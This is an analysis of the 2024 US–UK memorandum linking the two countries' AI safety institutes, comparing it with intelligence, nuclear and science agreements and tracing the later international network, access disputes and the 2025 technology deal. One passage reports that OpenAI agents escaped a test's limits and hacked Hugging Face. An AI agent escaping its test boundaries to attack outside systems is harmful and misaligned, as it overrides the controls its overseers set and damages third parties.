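The institutes' everyday work looks more like ordinary scientific cooperation, for which the two countries already had a binding agreement. Jo Johnson, the British science minister, and Judith Garber, a senior State Department official, signed it in Washington in September 2017. It was the first general science agreement between the two countries, although their agencies and universities had worked together for decades. Agreements of this kind rarely commit money. They set common terms for things like visiting researchers, access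 to laboratories and the ownership of inventions, so that people need not renegotiate them for each project. At the signing, the British government also announced £65 million for an American-based neutrino experiment.

The 2017 agreement also covers intellectual property, for which American science agreements normally follow a standard pattern. Each government may copy and distribute journal articles from joint work without paying royalties. A visiting researcher's inventions fall under the host institution's rules. Partners in joint research agree on who may exploit the results, and each side protects business information the other shares in confidence.

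The published summary of the AI memorandum does not cover ownership. That has probably mattered little so far, since the British institute released its main testing software as open source. It would matter more if the two teams jointly invented something valuable, such as a much better way of detecting a hidden ability in a model. The full memorandum may place the institutes' work under the 2017 agreement, which would already provide ownership terms, and a short summary could easily omit such a clause.

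The governments had also made two political declarations that touched on AI. In one, from September 2020, they said they would cooperate on AI research and development, recommend shared priorities, coordinate research programmes where this made sense and hold a regular dialogue. The declaration did not assign the work to new bodies or set a task whose completion could be checked.

Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak announced the Atlantic Declaration in Washington in June 2023. It was mainly an economic programme, covering critical minerals, clean energy, transfers of personal data and defence trade as well as technology. On AI, they promised to speed up cooperation on safe and responsible development, and Biden welcomed Sunak's plan for an international summit on AI safety. That summit took place at Bletchley Park, so the memorandum follows fairly directly from the Atlantic Declaration. The 2025 technology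 deal is a later agreement in the same series.

### The agreements side by side

The table puts the two declarations in one column because they differ little on most of these points.

| | AI memorandum, 2024 | UKUSA (intelligence), 1946 | Mutual Defence Agreement (nuclear), 1958 | Science agreement, 2017 | Declarations of 2020 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding | Agreement between two intelligence boards; status in international law unclear | Binding | Binding | Non-binding |
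| Signatories | Two cabinet ministers | A colonel and a general, for the boards | The US Secretary of State and a British diplomat | A science minister and a State Department official | 2020: the two governments; 2023: the President and the Prime Minister, by joint announcement |
| What they share | Test methods, research, information "across the breadth of their activities" | Intercepted messages, decoded texts, methods, equipment | Listed kinds of nuclear information; materials and parts since 1959 | Research and access to facilities | Priorities and plans |
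| Default rule | An intention to share, within laws and contracts | Share everything unless an exception applies | Share what one or both governments judge necessary | Decide project by project | None |
| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | Permanent liaison officials; other placements case by case | Joint working groups | Visits and exchanges of researchers | No specific arrangement |
| Duration | No date in the summary | Until either side gives notice | No expiry date since 2024; a government can still withdraw on notice from parts of it | Until it expires or either side gives notice | No set term |
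| Publication | Summary the next day; full text apparently unpublished | Founding texts in 2010; current text still secret in 2018 | Text public, most of the work secret | Text public | Texts public |

The AI memorandum differs most from UKUSA in its default rule for sharing information. Under the 1946 agreement, British codebreakers shared what they had with the Americans unless there was a reason not to, whereas testers at the British institute need permission to share. The UK government's summary covers a broad range of subjects the institutes may discuss, but it does not indicate that sharing is routine or that an institute must disclose when it is withholding something.

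The institutes' partnership is probably closer to US–UK cooperation on human intelligence than on signals intelligence. Engelsberg Ideas contrasts signals intelligence, where cooperation is "nearly all-or-nothing", with human intelligence, where each country works alone unless the two decide to run a particular operation together. The institutes also work separately by default and work together on particular models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3.

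The memorandum resembles UKUSA more closely in its plan for common methods. The 1946 appendix on codebreaking provided for shared names, reports on current tasks and the steady removal of duplicated work, which is roughly what "an interoperable programme of work" would involve if set out in detail. Two agencies might use different names for one cipher, the same kind of mismatch that skewed the first scores in the Llama 3.1 test, but the codebreakers had agreed on remedies before they signed. The institutes had no published guidance of that kind until July 2026.

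One could defend Donelan by comparing the AI partnership with an earlier stage of the intelligence partnership than 1946. The codebreakers of 1946 had worked together for six years and had just won a war, while the American institute was barely staffed when she and Raimondo signed. The 1941 visit is a fairer match, and the AI partnership compares reasonably well with it, because within eight months the institutes had published a joint test of a model they had examined before its release. But the 1941 visitors saw almost the whole British operation, and neither institute is known to have opened its files to the other to that extent.

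The UKUSA partnership has lasted eight decades, even though the 1945 draft let either side end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, if it thought this served its interests. It has probably lasted because each side kept producing intelligence that the other wanted and could not easily get alone. Britain, for example, had listening stations in parts of the world where the United States had few. This history also weakens the argument that the AI memorandum is fragile mainly because it is non-binding.

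It is less clear what would hold the institutes together in the same way. The Americans needed British experience in 2024 but have since run dozens of evaluations of their own. Britain still has skilled testers and software that American staff use, but an American official who wanted to save money or keep results at home could argue that the United States could manage without them. The War Department's wish for independence in 1943 did not end the wartime partnership, so growing American expertise need not end this one, though it does mean the British institute has to keep finding useful things to offer.

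The nuclear agreement is closest to the memorandum in how information is shared, since under both, someone judges each sensitive exchange before it happens. The ministers' worries also overlapped somewhat with nuclear policy, as Raimondo had mentioned AI's possible role in simulating nuclear war. But the nuclear agreement gives scientists a binding list of subjects on which they may exchange secrets, and permanent groups in which to do it. The memorandum has a general phrase instead of a list, which could cover more subjects but does not remove any of the legal obstacles.

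The memorandum is closest to the science agreement in substance and to the two declarations in legal form. It provides for research, common methods and possible exchanges of experts between two public scientific bodies, and commits no money. It is more concrete than either declaration because it assigns the work to named institutes and includes a joint test that outsiders could check. A minister would understandably rather compare a new partnership with the one between GCHQ and the NSA than with a scientific collaboration. The intelligence comparison has since become somewhat more accurate, because the institutes now concentrate more on national security and the Americans can test models in classified settings.

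The 1946 UKUSA agreement was one of the most secret the two countries ever made, yet anyone can now read its text, including which navy paid for the aerials. The AI memorandum was public from its first day and marked with a ceremony, but its full text is harder to find than UKUSA's. The two ministers could have followed the Mutual Defence Agreement by publishing the text and keeping only sensitive work secret.

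### Who controls what the institutes know

GCHQ and the NSA could promise to share nearly everything because they didn't need consent from the governments whose communications they intercepted, such as the Soviet Union's. The two AI safety institutes get their most valuable information from companies that can refuse to work with them. Neither minister could have promised on 1 April that the institutes would share everything they learned from unreleased models, because companies might then have stopped giving them access to those models.

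That does not explain all of the gap between the two agreements, because the institutes also write test questions, build software, work out scoring rules and keep records of their own mistakes. Except for classified questions, they could share all of this by default without consulting a developer. The 1945 draft had a stricter requirement to share results than methods. The institutes would need the reverse, sharing methods routinely but results on unreleased models only with permission. The published summary does not make this distinction, although the full text might.

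Intelligence officials do have a rule for information that belongs to somebody else. They call it originator control, because whoever first supplied the information decides where it goes. A 1961 agreement between the two governments on classified information, obtained by Privacy International, prohibits either from passing the other's secrets to a third government without approval. In accompanying letters, the recipient also undertook to protect the information to about the same degree as the supplier did, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

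A developer lending an unreleased model would want much the same conditions as a government supplying a secret. These would let it approve sharing between the two institutes once, in advance, knowing that its documents would go no further. The developer might also want a version of the 1946 rule that kept intelligence from any department where it might reach someone who could exploit it commercially. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the companies the institute tests compete with one another.

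Originator control can help prevent harm by letting a government stop its information from reaching a partner that might misuse it. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar, whom the United States detained for twelve days and sent to Syria, where he was tortured, after Canada passed on inaccurate intelligence. But governments have also applied the rule to their own oversight bodies, so a committee investigating shared intelligence may have to ask a foreign agency for permission, which it is unlikely to get. If companies controlled test results in the same way, they could keep a worrying finding from Parliament or Congress even when both institutes knew about it.

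Intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories also depend on private companies, but the state has legal power over the companies in those fields. Neither AI safety institute had such power over AI developers. From 1945 until 1975 the main American telegraph companies gave copies of international telegrams to the NSA and its predecessors without a court order. Today American and British law lets the agencies compel communications companies to help, subject to warrants or other approval. Nuclear weapons laboratories rely heavily on private contractors, but under the Atomic Energy Act the US government controls weapons information regardless of who produces it.

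Legislators could change that, but a legal power to test models would not by itself make the two governments share results. In 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers. If the institutes had been working under a rule like UKUSA's, the British might have lost early access to the models but still received the American results. The White House could have overridden the rule or ended it by giving notice, but either step would have meant dealing openly with an ally instead of making a request to a few companies.

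The duty to give notice would be the easiest provision for the institutes to borrow. An institute that could not share a finding would tell the other that it was withholding one and roughly how serious it was. Even this might break a confidentiality agreement, particularly if only one company had a model in testing and the other institute could guess which. Developers could solve the problem by agreeing to such notices when they first provide a model, before anyone knows whether the tests will find something embarrassing.

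## Similar agreements with other countries, and common standards

Raimondo and Donelan expected the AI partnership to widen within months, whereas the 1946 intelligence partnership took about ten years to bring in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to the UK government's summary, the partners remain committed to "developing similar collaborations with other countries" and, "to achieve this", intend to work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing. On paper, common standards were therefore a way of linking countries, but governments signed the agreements first and are still working on the standards.

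At the signing, Raimondo forecast a global network "built through numerous linkages between government-backed scientific institutions". Pairs of institutes would make agreements, and these would gradually link up. She expected more partnerships "in the weeks and months ahead", and the next one followed four days later.

### The agreements of 2024

Raimondo attended a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council in Leuven, Belgium, where the US institute and the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, committed to a dialogue. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) lists its subjects as benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. The dialogue was narrower than the memorandum, with no joint test or staff exchanges. The heads of the two bodies led the opening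 session in Washington on 11 July, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024).

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on 20 May, which the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) called a "strategic framework". It went further on staff and equipment than the US–UK summary did. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries "will put measures in place" for secondments, and the British institute would share its priority access to government computing power for joint research. The two institutes also planned to work with the American one on "systemic" safety, which means protecting the social systems where people introduce AI. Canada was still setting up its institute, and the ministers left the details to a later memorandum.

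The next day, at an AI summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They wanted their institutes' methods to be compatible, and wrote that cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together, several of them only "where appropriate". They also intended to promote the "development and adoption" of standards, which is slightly stronger than the US–UK summary, where the partners only intend to work on them.

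The leaders also stated a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. Raimondo was more definite and announced its launch at the summit, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Little of the network existed at that point. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the members to work out objectives, deliverables and timelines before their first meeting that November.

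Two more bilateral agreements came before or during that meeting. On 6 November Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation on research, information sharing, testing and international norms. Peter Kyle, who had become Technology Secretary after Labour won the July election, signed for Britain, so the policy continued after the change of government. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, mentions frameworks for intellectual property, which the US–UK summary does not. On 20 November the ministry's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) announced an arrangement with the EU that included joint testing of general-purpose models.

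### The international network

The US institute chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join separately from the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed it. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations, which fits Raimondo's idea of links between scientific bodies.

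NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a short guide to the meeting, lists four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and the inclusion of more countries. It also announces more than $11 million from governments and charities for research on AI-generated content such as fake images, but lists no money for running the network itself.

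The network linked all ten members without separate negotiations for each of the 45 possible pairs, though more loosely than bilateral agreements would. By late 2026, governments had announced bilateral arrangements for at least nine of those pairs. Raimondo had expected bilateral links to build up into a network, but several, including the UK–Australia memorandum, came after the network was formed.

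American priorities changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That October the United States signed technology deals with Japan and South Korea. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the deals would "refocus" the institutes' partnerships on metrology (the science of measurement) and standards. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), published by Japan's Cabinet Office, gives the full text of the deal with Japan. Its clause on the institutes gives them a shared mission to "promote AI innovation" by making AI secure and trustworthy, and uses the word "safety" only in the Japanese institute's name.

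The network changed in the same direction. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would become "Network Coordinator". It isn't clear how much this differs from the chair the Americans had held, but Britain now had the leading role.

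The United States remained a member of the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US institute with founding it, and lists the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence". The United States could easily have left, so it presumably still found membership useful.

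All ten members were still on the network's list when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Britain has also continued to make bilateral arrangements. It renewed its partnership with Canada in October, but the Cabinet Office's wording on staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations is cautious, and falls short of the 2024 promise on secondments. In November it agreed a joint statement with Norway, which is not a member of the network. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) covers AI security, computing and defence.

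### The UK–Australia memorandum

Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Like the US–UK memorandum, it was made public through an official overview and press releases. Less than three months earlier, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) in full. The table compares the three memoranda.

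| | US–UK, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | Australia–Canada, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | Summary | Overview and press releases | Full text |
| Information | All the institutes' activities, within laws and contracts | AI capabilities and risks, and good testing practice | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations, but nothing classified |
| Joint testing | At least one exercise on a public model | No exercise mentioned | Possible joint projects on testing tools |
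| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | "Open the door" to exchanges | "Facilitate exchanges of talent" |
| Other countries | Develop similar collaborations | Support the international network | No clause |
| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | Develop international best practice | Coordinate work on recognised guidelines and standards |
| Ending it | Not in the summary | Not in the overview | Six months' written notice |

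The British and Australian institutes can support a network that did not exist in April 2024. The UK government's press release also gives more prominence to AI-assisted cyber-attacks, and defences against them, than the US–UK summary does.

The main part of the US–UK memorandum that seems to be missing from the Australia–UK agreement is the promise of a joint test, though the signed text may include one. One possible reason is that Australia and the UK had already tested AI agents together in the network's 2025 exercise, so a promise to hold one test would have added little. Australia was also still establishing its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, but this is a less likely reason because the American institute was hardly further along when Raimondo signed.

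Like the Energy and Commerce memorandum, the Australia–Canada memorandum sets out how the two sides will run the work. Each government has 30 days to name responsible officials, and together they have 180 days to write a joint workplan, which a researcher could request from either one. Each pays its own costs, and they settle disputes by consultation. The memorandum does not authorise sharing classified information, and it leaves intellectual property to separate contracts. It is not publicly known whether Britain and Australia also have to write a workplan.

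Neither government has explained why it published an overview. The British may have preferred a summary, since the Australian department has published a memorandum in full, but the British have done so too.

### Whether the memorandum caused the others

All these arrangements came after the US–UK memorandum, but that is weak evidence that it caused them. Better evidence would be clauses copied from the memorandum, plans that changed noticeably after 1 April 2024, or a letter in which another government asked for the same terms.

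The dates mostly count against the idea that the US–UK memorandum led to the other agreements. Science|Business (2024) reported the Commission's plan to cooperate with the US institute in the same week the memorandum was signed. The EU–US dialogue also supported an earlier joint roadmap on measuring AI risks. Britain already counted Singapore as a partner in November 2023, and the agreement they signed a year later built on a memorandum from June 2023. The Canadian partnership and the Seoul statement both refer to Bletchley but not to the US–UK memorandum. The EU and Singapore reached their arrangement without Britain or the United States.

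The UK government published its summary of the American memorandum under the title "Collaboration on the safety of AI". Seven months later, Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum on "Collaboration on the Safety of Artificial Intelligence". The similar titles are a small sign of copying, and British officials may well have reused their own template. Comparing the full texts would show whether they also copied clauses.

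Some commentators see more of a connection. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the Seoul statement "builds on existing bilateral agreements", including the EU–US one. That may be true, but the Council describes a sequence of events and gives no evidence from the negotiations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that ten other countries had set up similar institutes, often with British help and partly because of the British institute's success. They credit the institute rather than the memorandum. Their figure is also doubtful. They link it to the British announcement of the Seoul statement, but Australia, one of the signatories, was still setting up its institute two years later.

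The most likely common cause is the Bletchley summit, where governments had already discussed common test methods and sharing results. The memorandum probably contributed less. It gave the British and American institutes several months' practice in working together before they and Singapore led the network's first joint test, on Llama 3.1. Without the memorandum, the network would probably still have existed, but its first test might have come later.

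### Standards and guidance

Nothing the British and American institutes have published with other governments is an international standard, which is a document that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization adopts after its national members vote. Auditors can check companies against such a standard, and governments can write it into contracts or laws.

The network has instead produced increasingly detailed advice. In San Francisco, its members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would disagree with these principles, and it would be hard to show that an assessment had failed to meet them.

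The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out points of consensus about testing that the members published early in 2026. Testers should state the purpose of a test before running it and match the model's settings to that purpose, which might be to find the best the model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. They should also give margins of error, check transcripts for faults and describe each test separately.

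This is sensible advice, but it would not make two institutes' scores match. The American and British teams in the Llama exercise could both have followed it and still reported different scores on the reading test, because they used different prompts. Readers would at least know what each team was trying to measure. A testing standard would need to fix the prompt or set rules for choosing it.

The members also said they had not agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be, or on how much testers should disclose. Canada's institute later argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as questions on biological weapons and methods of breaking safeguards. A reporting standard would have to specify exactly what testers should withhold.

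The guidance that the network completed in July 2026 is more specific. It is meant for third-party evaluators, and UK AISI described it as building on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated testing whose draft was open for public comment in February. This is the clearest case of one partner's methods contributing to an international text, which the memorandum's standards clause suggested might happen. The members plan to cover AI agents next.

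Shared software may have done as much as documents to make tests comparable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's tools. Teams that run the same code make many of the same testing choices without a standard to specify them, though they can still set different prompts and limits.

The American institute's current instructions make a formal standard harder to negotiate. By late November 2026 it had changed its name again. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its tasks include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The EU, which also belongs to the network, has a binding AI law and reason to want standards that support it. American officials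 can accept joint advice on margins of error without conceding anything to the EU, but they would probably resist a standard that European regulators could enforce against American companies.

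## What the memorandum leaves unspecified

The UK government summary of the US–UK memorandum leaves out the Australia–Canada text's rules on responsible officials, a workplan and notice. It also does not cover several matters specific to testing AI, such as access to unreleased models or what the institutes should do about an alarming result. Donelan's statement to the UK Parliament omits the same things. The signed text, which neither government appears to have published, may cover some of these matters. But the institutes have worked together for more than two and a half years, and most of these questions have come up in practice at least once.

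### Access to unreleased models

The only test described in the summary is of a model that is already public. Testing before release is more useful because the developer can still fix the model, delay it or decide not to publish its weights, which can't be taken back once people have downloaded them.

In early 2024 critics had good reason to doubt that companies would volunteer their models. Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had done so. In its manifesto for the July election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models.

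The reply to these critics is that the institutes got access anyway. Anthropic gave the British institute an unreleased model within three months of the signing, and the US institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of August. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute has much to offer beyond early access, but they still credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

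Voluntary access may have gone further than access required by statute would have. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave British testers access to models with some guardrails removed. A company that shared a model only to comply with a law would probably read the law narrowly.

This defence looked weaker after the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. According to Kelly, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

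The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens anyone who has not yet fixed theirs. It is less clear why sharing the models with a small group of British government testers would add much to the risk.

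The official who defended the request told Politico that it had been American policy "with every new frontier model". But the British institute had typically tested models before their release, so either the policy was recent or Washington had not applied it to Britain. A recent policy seems more likely, because *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported only in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

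In 2026 the British institute lost its access for 17 days because of the US government, the memorandum's other signatory. Critics in 2024 had mostly worried that companies would refuse to cooperate. Ministers seem to have won the access back by lobbying rather than by appealing to the memorandum.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

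Another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute's work and accepted that voluntary cooperation had made it possible, but concluded that such cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". More than two years after Labour took office, the committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, still listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

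A British statute would fill only part of the gap. The committee noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if that law conflicted with a White House request, a company would probably delay its British launch rather than defy Washington. The law would affect Google DeepMind most, because it is based in London.

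### When a test finds something dangerous

British testers might conclude, days before a launch, that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer might disagree. The summary does not specify whether the testers should then tell the Americans, how quickly, or whether the two institutes would advise the developer together. It also sets no level of danger at which these steps should begin. The institutes intend to share information across all their activities, which would cover such a finding, but this is not an emergency procedure.

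Without a procedure, the two governments could give a company conflicting advice, and the company could follow whichever advice it preferred. The governments could also lose days while lawyers in both countries read contracts.

So far the institutes have relied on companies to act on their findings. This has often worked, as it did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but the Commons committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company thinks the testers are wrong. It also found that Britain does not require developers to report incidents and has no power to stop a release.

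Washington has since addressed the reporting of security incidents, but not of dangerous test results. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) mentions that President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If companies comply, American officials will hear about more of these incidents. It is unclear whether they would pass the reports to London, since the memorandum's general intention to share applies only to the institutes.

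A wider agreement might eventually help. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an accord on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. It also reported that the British institute has acknowledged "significant limitations" in current safety methods. An accord could include a duty to warn other governments. But the G20 includes China and Russia, so its members would probably agree to less than two close allies could.

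### Publishing results and accepting them

The summary does not specify who may publish a joint result or whether one institute can stop the other from publishing it. The institutes could easily disagree, for example if British officials wanted to warn the public about an American model and the US institute preferred to wait.

The institutes have filled this gap for public models by jointly publishing their results on Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3. Their practice on unreleased models is mixed, because they have left much of the reporting to the companies. Developers evidently have a say in what is published. Outsiders can't tell whether either institute can veto what the other publishes.

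The summary also does not commit either institute to accepting the other's findings. Trade negotiators use the term "mutual recognition" for an arrangement in which one country accepts another's test certificate, so that a manufacturer does not have to have the same product tested twice. A "shared approach" to evaluations would make recognition easier, but the institutes could share every method and still insist on running each test themselves.

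The institutes have some reason not to rely on each other's results. On the Llama reading test, a team that had accepted the other's score would not have noticed how much the score depended on the prompt. Neither institute currently issues a pass or a fail, so there is also little for the other to recognise.

Duplication still means that a developer about to launch must support two teams, and that each team has less time for problems the other has not examined. The White House request went against recognition, because American agencies wanted to finish their own review before the British saw the models.

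Shared software and the international network's guidance have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Recognition of each other's tests would matter much more if Parliament followed the Commons committee's recommendation and gave the British government legal powers over model access. Developers could then face compulsory tests in Britain and voluntary ones in the United States, with no rule for counting tests done in one country towards those in the other.

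### Money, management and deadlines

The summary does not mention funding, so each institute has presumably paid its own costs. This is common in such agreements and works while both sides have enough money. But the institutes started with very unequal budgets, and long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power. If one side had to cut back, joint work could stop even if neither side had decided to end it.

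The 2025 technology deal did not add a funding commitment, since the text published by the White House states that nothing in it "commits the participants to the expenditure of funds". The deal does include plans for joint funding and shared computing time for scientific research, and names bodies such as the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. That clause names neither AI safety institute, although the British one belonged to a department that it does name.

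The summary also gives the partnership no committee, coordinator or regular meeting. Two directors who get on well can probably choose a model to test without any of these. They could do little in September 2026, when the request to withhold models came from a White House office that neither institute controls. Stan noted that Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico published its story. It is not publicly known whether they discussed the request. British officials could have raised the request in a joint committee before Politico reported it, although the committee could not have overruled the White House.

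The joint test was the only task in the memorandum that could be completed, and it had no deadline. The institutes carried it out in 2024. No published plan sets out what the partnership should do next, so nobody can judge whether it is behind schedule. The international network has its own plans, but those depend on all ten members.

### No end date and no exit

The law firm Akin Gump reported in *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024) that the partnership would take effect immediately, but its summary gives no end date.

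The memorandum has no expiry date, which spares officials the work of renewing it but also means that no one has to check whether its terms still fit a fast-changing field. The text, written in early 2024 around "at least one" test of a public model, looks dated beside what the institutes do now. An expiry date in April 2026, for example, would have forced the two governments to rewrite it, renew it or let it lapse.

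Britain has renewed its partnership with Canada, and a Cabinet Office statement less than two months old shows that the two countries' institutes still work together. By contrast, the last comparable joint document between Britain and the United States is the 2025 technology deal.

Because the memorandum is non-binding, either government could presumably drop it at any time. A notice period would still be useful, since the institutes may be halfway through a test and each may hold sensitive material from the other. Agreements on research or intelligence often require both sides to keep protecting such material after the agreement ends. The summary includes no such requirement, so the protection would have to come from secrecy laws and contracts with the companies, which do not depend on the memorandum.

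The memorandum has outlasted the tenures of nearly everyone who made it. Donelan left office in July 2024 and Raimondo in January 2025. Britain has since had two more prime ministers, Keir Starmer and then Burnham, and Trump has succeeded Biden as president. Both institutes have new names. Donelan's department also seems to no longer exist, since by September 2026 Narayan held his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

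None of these changes would have ended the memorandum automatically. The summary describes it as an agreement between the two governments, not between two ministers, and a renamed agency normally keeps its predecessor's arrangements. But because the memorandum is non-binding, it lasts only as long as officials want to use it, and by late 2025 the people who had wanted it no longer ran either government. The technology deal is the best evidence of what their successors thought of it.

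### The 2025 technology deal

Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) quoted Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, as explaining its purpose by saying that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack". The section on AI includes plans for data centres, scientific data sets, exports and research in space. Cooperation between the two institutes is the last of its eight priorities.

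That clause refers to "advancing the partnership" between the institutes, so the drafters assumed the partnership already existed. The table shows the clause next to the 2024 summary.

| | Summary of the memorandum, 2024 | Technology deal, 2025: clause on the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote AI safety and manage the risks of frontier models | A "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" |
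| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards, including for safety testing | Work "towards best practices in metrology and standards development" |
| Measurement | Shared methods, infrastructure and processes for evaluations | Metrology, as above |
| Joint testing | At least one exercise on a public model | Not named |
| Research | Joint technical research on AI safety | "Improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" |
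| Staff | "Explore personnel exchanges" | "Exchanging talent between the Institutes" |
| Information | Share across all activities, within laws and contracts | No provision |

The word "safety" appears in the deal only in the section on nuclear energy. That fits the Trump administration's preference for talking about security and innovation, and the British had already put "security" in their institute's name.

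The missing joint test matters less than it might seem, because nobody can improve their understanding of the most advanced models without testing them, and "most advanced" covers more than the public models in the 2024 promise. The 2025 wording on staff is also firmer because it drops "explore". The loss of the provision on sharing information looks more serious, because the institutes could study the same models under the 2025 clause and tell each other very little.

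Ministers later filled three gaps in the 2024 memorandum, at least on paper. They planned a ministerial working group, which would meet within six months to set priorities and oversee joint projects, and formal talks to review progress within a year and annually after that. They also allowed either government to end the deal by written notice, which would take effect after 180 days if the two could not agree on a date.

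The text also ties the technology deal to trade, a link absent from the 2024 summary. The deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade agreement whose general terms the two governments had announced that May. The deadlines for the working group and the reviews run from the date the technology deal becomes operative, not from its signing. So if Washington decided that trade talks had not moved enough, the six months might never start.

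British business does not seem to have expected this. The CBI, Britain's main employers' organisation, told its members that ministers would convene the working group by April 2026, which is roughly the deadline if counted from the signing.

### The suspension

The United States stopped implementing the deal within three months. Officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The British side said it came after the Americans pushed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership.

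That complaint is only partly fair. The British government had signed a text that made the technology deal depend on the trade deal, so it had little reason to be surprised when Washington linked them. It had a better argument against some of the demands. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) described American frustration over rules on food and industrial goods, which are ordinary subjects for a trade negotiation. IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* added the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on large technology companies that raises about £800 million a year. Britain could reasonably argue that its internet safety law and its taxes were domestic matters.

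Kratsios announced the American position on social media the next day. According to News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*, he cited Section III of the deal and said work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on trade. The signed wording, however, is "substantive progress being made", which does not put the burden on either country.

Section III also contains the exit clause, which Kratsios does not seem to have used. Had Washington given formal notice on 16 December 2025, the deal would have ended by mid-June 2026 unless the two sides chose a later date. By relying on the memorandum's trade condition instead, the Americans kept the deal available as a bargaining tool and had no deadline for a decision.

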